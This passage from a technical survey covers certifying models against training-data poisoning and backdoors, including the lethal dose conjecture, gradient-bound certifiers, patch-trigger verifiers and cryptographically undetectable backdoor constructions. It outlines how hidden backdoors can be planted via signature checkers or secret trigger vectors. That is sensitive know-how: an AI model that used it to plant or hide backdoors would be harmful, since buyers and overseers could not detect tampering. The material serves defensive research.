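The difficult step is finding how many label flips would change each model's prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts from weighted similarities between the new input and the training examples. In the versions they use, the weights do not depend on the labels. With two possible labels, the best attack is therefore to flip the most influential labels first until the prediction changes, and the number of flips made is the exact answer. With more possible labels, finding the exact number for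 a particular target label is NP-hard, but they calculate close upper and lower bounds.

On CIFAR-10, ten parts withstood a median of 219 flips and 1,000 parts withstood 173, a reported improvement of 26.5% with 100 times fewer parts. On MNIST, 12 parts withstood 356 flips and 1,200 parts withstood 82. These comparisons keep the type of model fixed. Levine and Feizi's 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is higher than both CIFAR-10 figures above, but it comes from a different model and a slightly different median. The advantage of few parts also depends on strong regularization, a penalty in training that stops the model from following individual labels too closely. With weak regularization, more parts helped.

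Partitioning may be unnecessary for such models. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, while a plain vote among models trained on 1,000 separate parts can certify at most 500. In several experiments, a single model had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same type.

However, these certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, with high probability the outputs differ from those of the kernel method by an amount of order ln(w)/√w. Without the constant in that bound, a user cannot tell whether the certificate holds for a particular network. The CIFAR-10 model was also simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, so it computed a linear function of features that another network had already learned. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried networks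 of ordinary width, using bounds on the whole training run, and again improved on the plain certificate when there were few parts.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. Suppose the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict the label of a given input reliably. The conjecture is that, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n additions and removals, up to a constant factor. If N/n of the N examples are bad, a random sample of n examples will contain one bad example on average. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore the data, since poisoning cannot affect them.

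Wang and colleagues prove matching bounds in two extreme cases. In one, the learner can already sort the inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat any learner by changing on the order of N/k. In the other, the learner has to memorise unrelated labels for m inputs, and the corresponding figures are m and N/m. For classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions, they prove a limit on how much poisoning any learner can tolerate, but only a lower bound on n, so the match is less complete.

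Nobody seems to have published a general proof or refutation of the conjecture, which probably needs a condition on how noisy the labels can be. Suppose the same input appears a million times, with label 1 in 51% of cases and label 0 otherwise. A learner needs about 1,100 of these examples to identify the more common label three times out of four, so N/n is about 900. But label 1 leads by 20,000 in the full dataset, so an attacker has to add that many zeros to cancel its majority. As the labels approach an even split, the ratio of the number of zeros needed to N/n grows without limit.

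*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) also argues that the conjecture may be too pessimistic about attackers who can only add examples and want to lower overall accuracy rather than change one prediction. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a related limit. If an attacker controls a small share η of the data, any learner can suffer extra error of order √(dη), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the set of possible classifiers is.

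If the conjecture is true, partitioning is already optimal up to a constant factor. When each part has n examples and the vote has a solid majority, the number of changes it tolerates is a fixed fraction of N/n. Any large improvement must then come from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on more varied distortions of each image. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the number of changes the vote could tolerate roughly doubled. On traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

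### What has to be trusted

The largest certificates on CIFAR-10 depend on features that the poisoning budget does not cover. Levine and Feizi learned these features from the CIFAR-10 images without labels, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues reused them. The certificate for label flips does not apply if an attacker can also alter the images, because one bad image may change the features and so affect every model.

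Rosenfeld and colleagues trained some of their feature extractors on other data. To distinguish the digits 1 and 7, they used the other eight digits. To distinguish dogs from fish, they used ImageNet after removing all images with those labels. This keeps labels in the new dataset from influencing the features, but someone still has to vouch for the extractor's training data.

Trusted features can account for most of a certificate's strength. In a specialised version of their method for the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 training labels, almost half of them. That is possible only if the images separate into two groups without labels, so that the labels are needed only to name the groups. The plain vote on CIFAR-10 does not use trusted features, and half its test images are certified against only nine changes.

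## Can an ordinary training run be proved robust to tampered data?

To prove that a single model is robust, rather than a vote among many, the certifier follows the whole training run and computes a set that contains every combination of weights the attacker could have caused. It then checks whether all the models in that set give the same answer.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces a general method of this kind, called Abstract Gradient Training. It works for any model trained by gradient descent or one of its common variants.

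### Following the weights through training

At each step of gradient descent, the computer takes a batch of training examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how the average loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

Abstract Gradient Training stores a lower and an upper bound for every weight. Both start at the weight's initial value. Each training step then has four parts:

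1. Bound the network's outputs on every example in the batch, letting the weights vary within their bounds and the data vary as much as the attacker can change it.
2. Work backwards through the network to bound each example's gradient, with and without tampering.
3. For each weight, add up the bounds on the untampered gradients, add the n largest changes that tampering could make, and divide by the batch size. Here n is the poisoning budget.
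4. Subtract the step size times the largest possible gradient from the weight's lower bound, and the step size times the smallest possible gradient from its upper bound.

The proof is by induction. The bounds are correct at the start. If they are correct before a step, and the gradient bounds are also correct, the new bounds contain every result the step could produce.

A model with one weight, θ, shows how this works. It predicts θx, and θ starts at 0. There are four training examples, all with x = 1 and y = 1, and every batch contains all four. The loss is (θx − y)²/2, so the gradient for one example is θ − y. The step size is 0.5. The attacker can change one of the four labels to any value between 0 and 2.

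In the first step, each clean gradient is −1. Moving one label by 1 shifts the average of the four gradients by 0.25, so the average lies between −1.25 and −0.75. The update subtracts half of this average from the starting value θ = 0, so the new θ lies in [0.375, 0.625].

In the second step, each clean gradient is θ − 1, which lies between −0.625 and −0.375. With tampering, the average gradient lies between −0.875 and −0.125. The new lower bound on θ is 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.4375, and the new upper bound is 0.625 + 0.4375 = 1.0625.

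Suppose the model answers "yes" when θx is above 0.5. For a test input x = 1, θx lies in [0.4375, 1.0625]. This range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so there is no certificate.

No permitted attack can change this answer, but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it. Let m be the average of the four labels, which the attacker can set anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25. The first step gives θ = 0.5m and the second gives θ = 0.75m, so the true range of the final θ is [0.5625, 0.9375]. Every value in that range gives the answer "yes".

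### Why the bounds loosen

The update subtracts half of θ − m from θ, so θ appears twice. To reach the lower bound of 0.4375, θ would have to be 0.375 in one place and 0.625 in the other, which interval arithmetic allows.

Lorenz and colleagues point out in their analysis of *FullCert* that subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. The bounds on a weight can therefore never get narrower during training, even though the range of possible weights often shrinks in real gradient descent. In the example, the distance between two runs that start from different weights and use the same data halves at every step, while the interval bounds widen by at least 50%.

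| Step | θ without tampering | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.38 to 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 to 1.09 | 0.28 to 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.73 to 1.21 | −0.68 to 2.62 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 | −13.17 to 15.17 |

The true range never becomes wider than 0.5. After ten steps the interval bounds are 28 wide and say almost nothing about the model.

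Neural networks add further difficulties because their weights are unknown during training. When a verifier checks a finished model against changes to the input, the weights are known, so each layer only adds up known multiples of its inputs. During training, each layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, and the backward pass multiplies the results by the weights of later layers. The linear bounds used for input verification must be extended to cover such products. Sosnin and colleagues extended them to uncertain weights, but found that plain intervals were sometimes tighter for shallow, wide networks, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound for each weight.

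The problem is also much larger. Verifying a network with 100 ReLU units on one input requires splitting at most 100 units into active and inactive cases. Training it for 100 steps on batches of 100 examples raises that maximum to a million, because each unit can be active or inactive separately for every example at every step.

Abstract Gradient Training also picks the n most damaging examples separately for each weight. A real attacker has to choose one set of n examples for all the weights, so the bounds include combinations of weights that no attack could produce.

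### What Abstract Gradient Training has certified

If the attacker can only make changes of limited size, the user can leave the training algorithm as it is. If the attacker can insert anything, one bad example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training has to clip each component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. After clipping, n inserted examples contribute at most nκ/b to each component of the average gradient over a batch of b. In this case, the certificate applies only to a model trained with clipping.

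The budget n limits the number of tampered examples in each batch. An attacker who changes n examples in the whole dataset cannot put more than n in any batch, so the certificate covers that attacker too. An attacker who changes more than n examples may also stay within the budget if they are spread evenly across batches, but this holds only with some probability unless the user knows where the tampered examples are.

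The most direct comparison with partition-and-vote uses MNIST and an attacker who flips labels. Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 numbers, because the interval bounds are loose for problems with more than two classes. Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds in a few seconds, whereas Levine and Feizi's 3,000 models would take about 20 hours to train. But Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy was higher for every number of flipped labels, and Abstract Gradient Training beat the label smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues only when that number was small.

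The other experiments used data with less variety or trained only part of a network:

- For household electricity use, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units had useful bounds on its average error even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example.
- For retinal scans, the model had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units. Sosnin and colleagues trained it without the rarest disease, drusen, then fine-tuned only the dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning.
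- For a network that predicts steering angles from road images, they fine-tuned the dense layers on one video with difficult lighting and bounded the error when some of its labels were wrong.

In the last two cases, the earlier layers have to be trusted, much like the image features in the strongest partition certificates. The retinal result also shows that beyond 600 wrong labels, a user who cares only about the guarantee would do better to skip the fine-tuning.

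Wrong labels loosen the bounds much more than small changes to the inputs do. On a toy dataset of two interleaved half-circles, five flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as 200 points with slightly altered inputs did. This is partly because a flipped label is a large change, from 0 to 1, while the inputs could move only a little.

Sosnin and colleagues also ran some simple attacks to see how close they came to the bounds. None broke the bounds, and on the electricity data none came close. Since the attacks were partly random, some of the gap may be due to weak attacks rather than loose bounds.

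Training with a certificate typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, according to Sosnin and colleagues. They measured 1.3 times the ordinary running time for the steering network, 1.5 for MNIST, 2.1 for electricity and 9.6 for the retinal scans. The restrictions on how the user trains are a greater burden than the extra computation. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. A run designed only for accuracy may therefore have no useful certificate, even if the resulting model is robust.

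### Solving each step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids the loss of precision within a step by writing the forward pass, backward pass and weight update as constraints of one optimisation problem. For each weight, a solver finds the smallest and largest values the step can produce. The problem is a mixed-integer bilinear program because its constraints contain products of two unknowns and on-off switches for the ReLU units.

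In the one-weight example, the solver would treat θ as a single number throughout the update. The new weight is then 0.5θ + 0.5m, with θ between 0.375 and 0.625 and m between 0.75 and 1.25. This gives [0.5625, 0.9375], exactly the true range. The bounds can now shrink from one step to the next, because a higher θ has a higher gradient, so the update subtracts more from it.

Lorenz and colleagues compared their method with *FullCert*, which uses only intervals. They used networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, and the attacker could change every value of every training input by up to the stated amount.

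| Dataset | Training examples | Allowed change | Certified accuracy, intervals | Certified accuracy, MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-circles | 100 | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| | | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two species | 50 | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| | | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| | | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three species | 100 | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| | | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 369 | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
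| | | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

Abstract Gradient Training, also run on the half-circles, certified 82.3% at 0.001 and 69.0% at 0.01. All three methods do about equally well when the permitted change is tiny, because little looseness builds up. At 0.01, solving each step exactly gains about ten points. The Iris test sets contain only 25 flowers, so the difference on three species is one flower.

Lorenz and colleagues also report that their results vary much less between random seeds than FullCert's, but they probably mixed up units. They give a standard deviation of 0.05 for their method, MIBP-Cert, with a mean of 83.3%, and 3.60 for FullCert. With 200 test points, each run's accuracy is a multiple of half a percentage point, so runs that average 83.3% can't have a standard deviation as low as 0.05 points. If the 0.05 is a fraction, the standard deviation is about 5 points, and MIBP-Cert varies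 less than FullCert only at the largest change.

Writing training as constraints lets the user describe almost any kind of error in the data. Lorenz and colleagues used a survey of 714 older adults to train a model that predicts how often they see a doctor. Some respondents hadn't answered the question about mental health. For 98.6% of the test cases, no way of filling in the missing answers could have changed the model's prediction. When the people in the training data could have overstated their mental health by one grade, the share was 91.5%. The method is incomplete and may have failed to prove that the other 8.5% of predictions are stable, so Lorenz and colleagues' conclusion that such overstatement can alter them doesn't follow. The model was also right only 56.3% of the time.

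Exact steps take far more computation than intervals. On the half-circles, training a network with 102 weights for one pass over 100 points took about 19 seconds at the smallest permitted change, compared with 0.01 seconds for intervals. In a separate test of the first pass only, the time rose from 0.75 seconds for 27 weights to 27.7 seconds for 152. Each additional weight adds two optimisation problems and makes all the others larger.

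### Solving the whole run at once

MIBP-Cert still loses information between steps, because it passes on only a lower and an upper bound for each weight. This did not loosen the bounds in the one-weight example, but it does if the step size is 1.5. The first step then overshoots, giving θ = 1.5m, which is between 1.125 and 1.875. The second gives −0.5θ + 1.5m, which equals 0.75m as before, so the true range is again [0.5625, 0.9375]. But a solver given only the bounds on θ can combine a high θ with a low m, although a high θ can only have come from a high m, so it returns the wider range [0.1875, 1.3125].

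The remedy is to solve several steps together. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on 128 points from the half-circles, training a model of ten weights for 14 steps with one flipped label. The width in the table is the sum of the widths of the bounds on all ten weights.

| Steps solved together | Width of the bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
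| 3 | 79.0 | 15 hours |
| 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| 7 | 65.1 | 19 hours |
| 14 (the whole run) | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving the whole run gave the tightest bounds and took less time than solving three, five or seven steps together. It needs only one pair of problems per weight, and each run starts from known weights instead of a wide range. The bounds for seven steps were looser than for five, probably because many of those problems hit the one-hour time limit. The bounds for a single flip can be checked by retraining the model 128 times with a different label flipped each time. Every bound from the whole-run solution matched the result of one of these flips.

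Even perfect bounds on each weight are slightly loose, because they allow combinations of weights that never occur together. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, removes this looseness by putting the data changes, the training run and the test predictions into a single optimisation problem. Each training example has a switch that is 1 if the attacker changes it, and the switches can add up to at most n. The solver looks for the changes that cause the most errors on the test set.

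As it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the best attack it has found and an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. Anyone can reproduce the attack by retraining, and the bound is a valid certificate even if the solver stops early. When the two numbers are equal, they give the exact worst-case damage. The method is therefore sound and, given enough time, complete.

So far it works only for very small problems. All the models had a single linear layer, and the datasets were these:

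| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Halfmoons (half-circles) | 100 | 40 | 9, computed from 2 |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | 10 |

On Halfmoons, with a one-hour limit, the solver proved its answer optimal only for fewer than six flipped labels. For six or more, it still returned a valid certificate, but not an exact one. The number of combinations to check grows quickly, from 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 to 75 million for five and 1.2 billion for six. The method includes a search that retrains many models in parallel on a graphics processor, and this search can try every combination for up to about four flips, so the optimality proofs on Halfmoons extend only about one flip beyond brute force.

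The paper also reports that the earlier incomplete methods certified 0% of test examples in every setting tested. MIBP-Cert achieved 81.4% on similar data, but that figure is for shifts of 0.01 in the inputs, whereas the exact method was tested mainly against changed labels and replaced examples. One wrong label among 100 also has much more influence than one among the thousands used to test Abstract Gradient Training.

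The exact attacks are useful in their own right because they show the worst case. On the diabetes data, the solver searched for the 50 label changes that would do most to stop the model from learning. The changes it found made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

### One random seed and one order of the data

All these certificates fix the starting weights, data order and settings, so each applies to a single training run. They also assume that each tampered example keeps the original's position in the data order. The certificates hold even if the attacker knows all of this, so the user doesn't have to keep the random seed secret. But if the user trains again with a different seed, the old certificate doesn't cover the new model, and the user must compute a new one from scratch.

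The assumption about order is easy to violate by accident. Deleting one example can shift all the later ones into different batches, just as it can with partitions, but the bounds for removed examples assume that one batch shrinks and the others stay the same. An assignment rule like Levine and Feizi's, which depends only on the example itself, avoids this problem too.

One can drop these assumptions, but the bounds get looser. Suppose θ in the one-weight example could start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. After two steps with step size 0.5, its true range would be [0.4625, 1.0375] instead of [0.5625, 0.9375]. The lower end is now below 0.5, so even an exact method could no longer certify the answer "yes". Sosnin and colleagues mention that one can allow for any order of the data by taking the worst gradients at every step over the whole dataset instead of over one batch.

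The user also has to control the training run, or at least be able to repeat it exactly. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights to inspect.

### Tampering with the training data and the input together

The one-weight example shows why separate certificates for poisoning and for changed inputs do not rule out a backdoor attack, which uses both. After two steps, tampering with a label can lower the output for x = 1 no further than 0.5625. Without tampering, θ is 0.75, and an attacker who can change x by up to 0.2 can lower the output to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Both outputs are above 0.5, so each attack fails on its own. Together they lower the output to 0.5625 × 0.8 = 0.45, which changes the answer. If x can change by only 0.1, the lowest output is about 0.506, and the combined attack fails.

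*FullCert* was the first deterministic method for such combined attacks. It bounds the weights during training as Abstract Gradient Training does with intervals, then also lets the test input vary when it bounds the output. For models trained from scratch, Lorenz and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75% on the half-circles with changes of up to 0.001 to every training and test value, and 60% on the MNIST digits 1 and 7 with changes of up to 0.0001. Random guessing would score about 50% on both.

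The MNIST result offers no practical protection. Image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the image would erase a change of 0.0001. Certified accuracy rose when the model was first trained on 100 examples that the attacker could not alter. This fits the example above, since a model that starts close to its final weights needs fewer training steps, so the bounds have less time to grow.

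Abstract Gradient Training can also cover combined attacks on the training data and the test input, again with deterministic guarantees. On the retinal scans, however, changes of 0.009 to the test image brought certified accuracy below 50% even with clean training data. Much of the combined certificate's weakness therefore comes from the test-time part, for which tighter verifiers already exist.

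BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. It trains 1,000 models on random samples of the data with random noise added, then has them vote. The certificate covers an attacker who changes a small number of features or labels by any amount, whereas FullCert covers small changes to all of them. Lorenz and colleagues found that each method did well against the kind of attacker it was designed for and poorly against the other kind. BagFlip's certificates also apply to the models' combined vote, not to the single model that ordinary training would produce.

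Taheri and colleagues use barrier certificates, an idea from control theory, so they don't need to follow the bounds from step to step. A barrier is a function B of the weights that is at most zero at the starting weights and positive at all weights that would give a wrong answer. No training step can take B from zero or below to above zero, whatever the attacker does. If such a function exists, training can never reach those weights.

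For the one-weight model with step size 0.5, the function B(θ) = θ − 1.25 can be used to prove that θ never exceeds 1.25. B is negative at the start. If θ is at most 1.25 before a step, the new weight 0.5θ + 0.5m is at most 0.625 + 0.625 = 1.25. This one check covers any number of steps, whereas the interval bounds had already passed 15 after ten steps.

For a neural network, it is hard to find such a function and to check the third property for all possible weights. Taheri and colleagues fit the barrier to a finite sample of training runs, so their guarantee is probabilistic, like BagFlip's. A barrier checked for every possible step would give a deterministic guarantee.

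## Can a finished model be proved free of a backdoor?

A company that buys a finished model usually cannot repeat the training run. It has the weights and perhaps some test data of its own. The seller may have planted a backdoor, or may have trained in good faith on data that someone else had poisoned.

The buyer can still certify individual inputs, because a verifier needs only the weights. Whatever the seller did, a certificate rules out every trigger within the certified radius of that one input. It does not rule out larger changes, such as a sticker. Ruling out a backdoor requires a proof that covers many inputs at once.

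### Ruling out small patches

Many backdoors use a small patch as the trigger, which makes the model give almost any image stamped with it the label the attacker chose. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) presents a verifier that checks whether any patch of a chosen size, stamped at the same place on every image in a set, can make the model give them all a particular label. Pham and Sun used patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which fit in 676 places on a 28 × 28 image.

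At each place, the verifier lets the nine pixels take any value from black to white. For each image, it uses linear bounds to work out a condition that the nine values must meet to give that image the target label. If no choice of nine values meets all the conditions, no patch at that place works on the whole set. The proof can succeed even when every image is vulnerable on its own, for example because one image needs a bright pixel where another needs a dark one.

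Pham and Sun tried this on 51 networks trained on clean handwritten digits, using up to 100 test images and each of the ten labels as a target. They proved 455 of the 510 network-label pairs safe. Most of the networks had three to five layers of 10 to 50 units. Verifying the widest, which had 1,024 units per layer, took about four hours per label.

These proofs don't rule out a patch that works on 99 of the 100 images, which would still be a serious backdoor. Pham and Sun add a statistical test to address this. A patch that works on 90% of images works on five random images at once with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If such a patch exists, the verifier can prove at most 41% of random sets of five images safe. If it proves clearly more than 41% safe, the buyer can reject the hypothesis that such a patch exists, with a small probability of error. At these settings, Pham and Sun cleared three of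 six small networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The average time per label ranged from half an hour to the ten-hour limit.

The search also finds triggers. Pham and Sun trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The backdoor worked well enough to test in 33 of them, and the search recovered the planted white square in all 33. But in a clean network, it found patches with a success rate of at least 80% for two labels. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it, although an attacker could use it either way.

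A proof for 3 × 3 patches does not cover larger ones, which need a separate run of the verifier, and the method does not cover triggers that vary freely from image to image. There is also probably no efficient way to replace the sample of images with all possible images. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proved that deciding whether some patch works on every permitted image is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Refuting robustness takes one search for an input that changes the answer, but here each candidate patch needs its own search for an image on which it fails. Unless several complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same, no method can always settle the question with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier.

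Wurm also warns about search methods that let pixel values vary continuously when real patches can take only certain values. Such a search can stop at a value between the permitted ones and make a clean network look backdoored. Size is also an obstacle, since provers based on constraint solvers stall on models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025).

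### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Someone who has the backdoor's secret key can change the model's answer by slightly changing the input. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

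Their first theorem concerns testers who can only query the model and see its answers. It applies to every kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on their existence. They are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

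The seller adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid. In a loan application, the signature could sit in the least significant digits of the requested amount. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. A buyer who reads the weights might notice the checker but couldn't trigger it.

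The second theorem covers testers with full access, which includes every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. It applies to much narrower classes of model. In the main one, the network has a single hidden layer and answers with the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

The vectors g₁ to gₘ and the shifts b₁ to bₘ are random, and training sets only the weights w₁ to wₘ. The product g·x multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

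A dishonest seller chooses a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is close to a number halfway between two consecutive integers, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum and the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing these vectors from the random ones an honest seller would draw requires solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that post-quantum cryptographers assume are infeasible to solve.

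"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves a similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a direction with few non-zero entries along which random data vary unusually much. In the cosine version, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover k, the secret vector that triggers the backdoor, by subtracting one from the other.

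### What this means for tests and verifiers

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. Their first theorem fully supports this for a buyer who can only send queries. The second theorem rules out an efficient test that works on every model for a buyer who has the weights, but good tests may still exist for particular architectures or for cruder backdoors.

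Sound verifiers can exist without contradicting the theorems. But if a backdoor is undetectable, every fast, sound verifier must fail on almost all honest models too when the radius includes the trigger. A sound verifier never certifies an input when a trigger within the radius changes the answer, so it would certify none of the triggerable inputs in the backdoored model. If a fast one could certify many of the same inputs in honest models, the difference would reveal the backdoor. A slow, complete verifier may still succeed on a small network, because the theorems concern how the difficulty grows with size.

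In the cosine networks, even an honestly trained model may not qualify for a certificate. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The key therefore gives the seller no real advantage.

Their own construction does give one, and it works in deep networks. The first layer multiplies the inputs by a random matrix to produce fewer values, and training never changes this matrix. The seller picks a secret vector z with entries of 1 and −1, then draws the matrix so that it sends z almost to zero. Adding z to an input therefore barely affects what the later layers receive, so the output stays nearly the same even when it should change. The earlier backdoors instead change outputs that should stay the same.

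Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in distinguishing the two kinds of matrix. For n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 values, that bound is roughly 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the tester would be right at most about 55% of the time. Finding a vector like the seller's would not prove that a matrix is backdoored, because honest matrices have such vectors too. The seller knows one, but finding one is infeasible for anyone else under standard lattice assumptions. The proof requires integer inputs and later layers that neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. Ordinary image classifiers usually don't meet its conditions because their first layer is trained.

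*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that works with any training method, provided that the seller then obfuscates the model, rewriting it to hide how it works without changing its outputs. The construction is purely theoretical, and known methods for the kind of obfuscation it needs are far too slow. A buyer could also refuse to accept obfuscated models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers, which the 2022 proof did not cover because it needs weights drawn from a known random distribution.

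| Construction | Models | What the tester sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any | answers to queries | one-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | one hidden layer, random first-layer weights | all weights and training data | lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | any, after obfuscation | all weights | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
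| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep, with a fixed random first layer | all weights | none for hiding it; lattice problems for the seller's advantage |

All four constructions need a seller who controls more than the training labels. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can plant a trigger only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The training procedure learned the rule from those labels, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. However, the defender needs inputs known to contain the trigger. These might come from an investigation after an attack, but a buyer checking a new model rarely has any. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

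### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Training a model a little more can fail to remove a backdoor that its buyer can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, though the buyer would notice that training had no effect.

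Randomized smoothing is another option because it guarantees stable predictions even for a maliciously designed model. But it stops only triggers that are small compared with the noise, and a seller who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can mislabel the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. The model then gives every noisy copy of that input the wrong label, with almost no loss of accuracy on other inputs.

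One proposed defense runs the model on random inputs far from the one in question and calculates the answer from those outputs. Suppose the correct output is known to be a linear function of the input. The method picks two random points on a line through the input x, gets the model's output at each, and extrapolates back to x. If the points are at distances 9 and 10 from x and the outputs are 19 and 21, the answer at x is 1. The method doesn't use the model's output at x, so a backdoor there has no effect. It repeats the calculation with other random points and takes the median answer, in case some of their outputs are corrupted too.

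Extending a line magnifies errors. If the two outputs were 19.1 and 20.9, each off by 0.1, the calculated answer would be 2.9 instead of 1. With n input values, the basic theorem guarantees a final error of at most δ only if the model's error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 784 inputs and a final error of 0.1, that limit is about 0.000006. But the method needs no training data, and the number of queries does not grow with n.

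The theorem also assumes the inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster with the degree. For functions of yes-or-no inputs that depend mainly on a few simple patterns, such as shallow decision trees, their method can clean the entire model. It queries the model to find the important patterns, then estimates the weight of each from fresh, trusted data. The result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the seller supplied.

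A buyer can easily check the model's average accuracy on a random sample. The assumption about the true function is harder to check, and no one knows how to meet it for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. For now, removing a backdoor without detecting it works for problems with a simple known structure, where buyers often have the least need for someone else's model.

### Proving how the seller trained the model

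The seller could instead prove where the weights came from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a proof of training data. In their protocol, the seller gives an auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The checks work as follows:

1. The seller commits in advance to the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise the seller could invent a run that starts next to the final weights, or choose an order that steers training towards them.
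2. The auditor looks for unusual jumps in the weights or in the loss on separate validation data.
3. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint fits the examples it has supposedly just seen unusually well. Models memorise recent examples slightly and then partly forget them, so invented checkpoints tend to fail this test.
4. The auditor retrains a few suspicious segments and checks that the results are close to the saved checkpoints. They won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small differences between runs.

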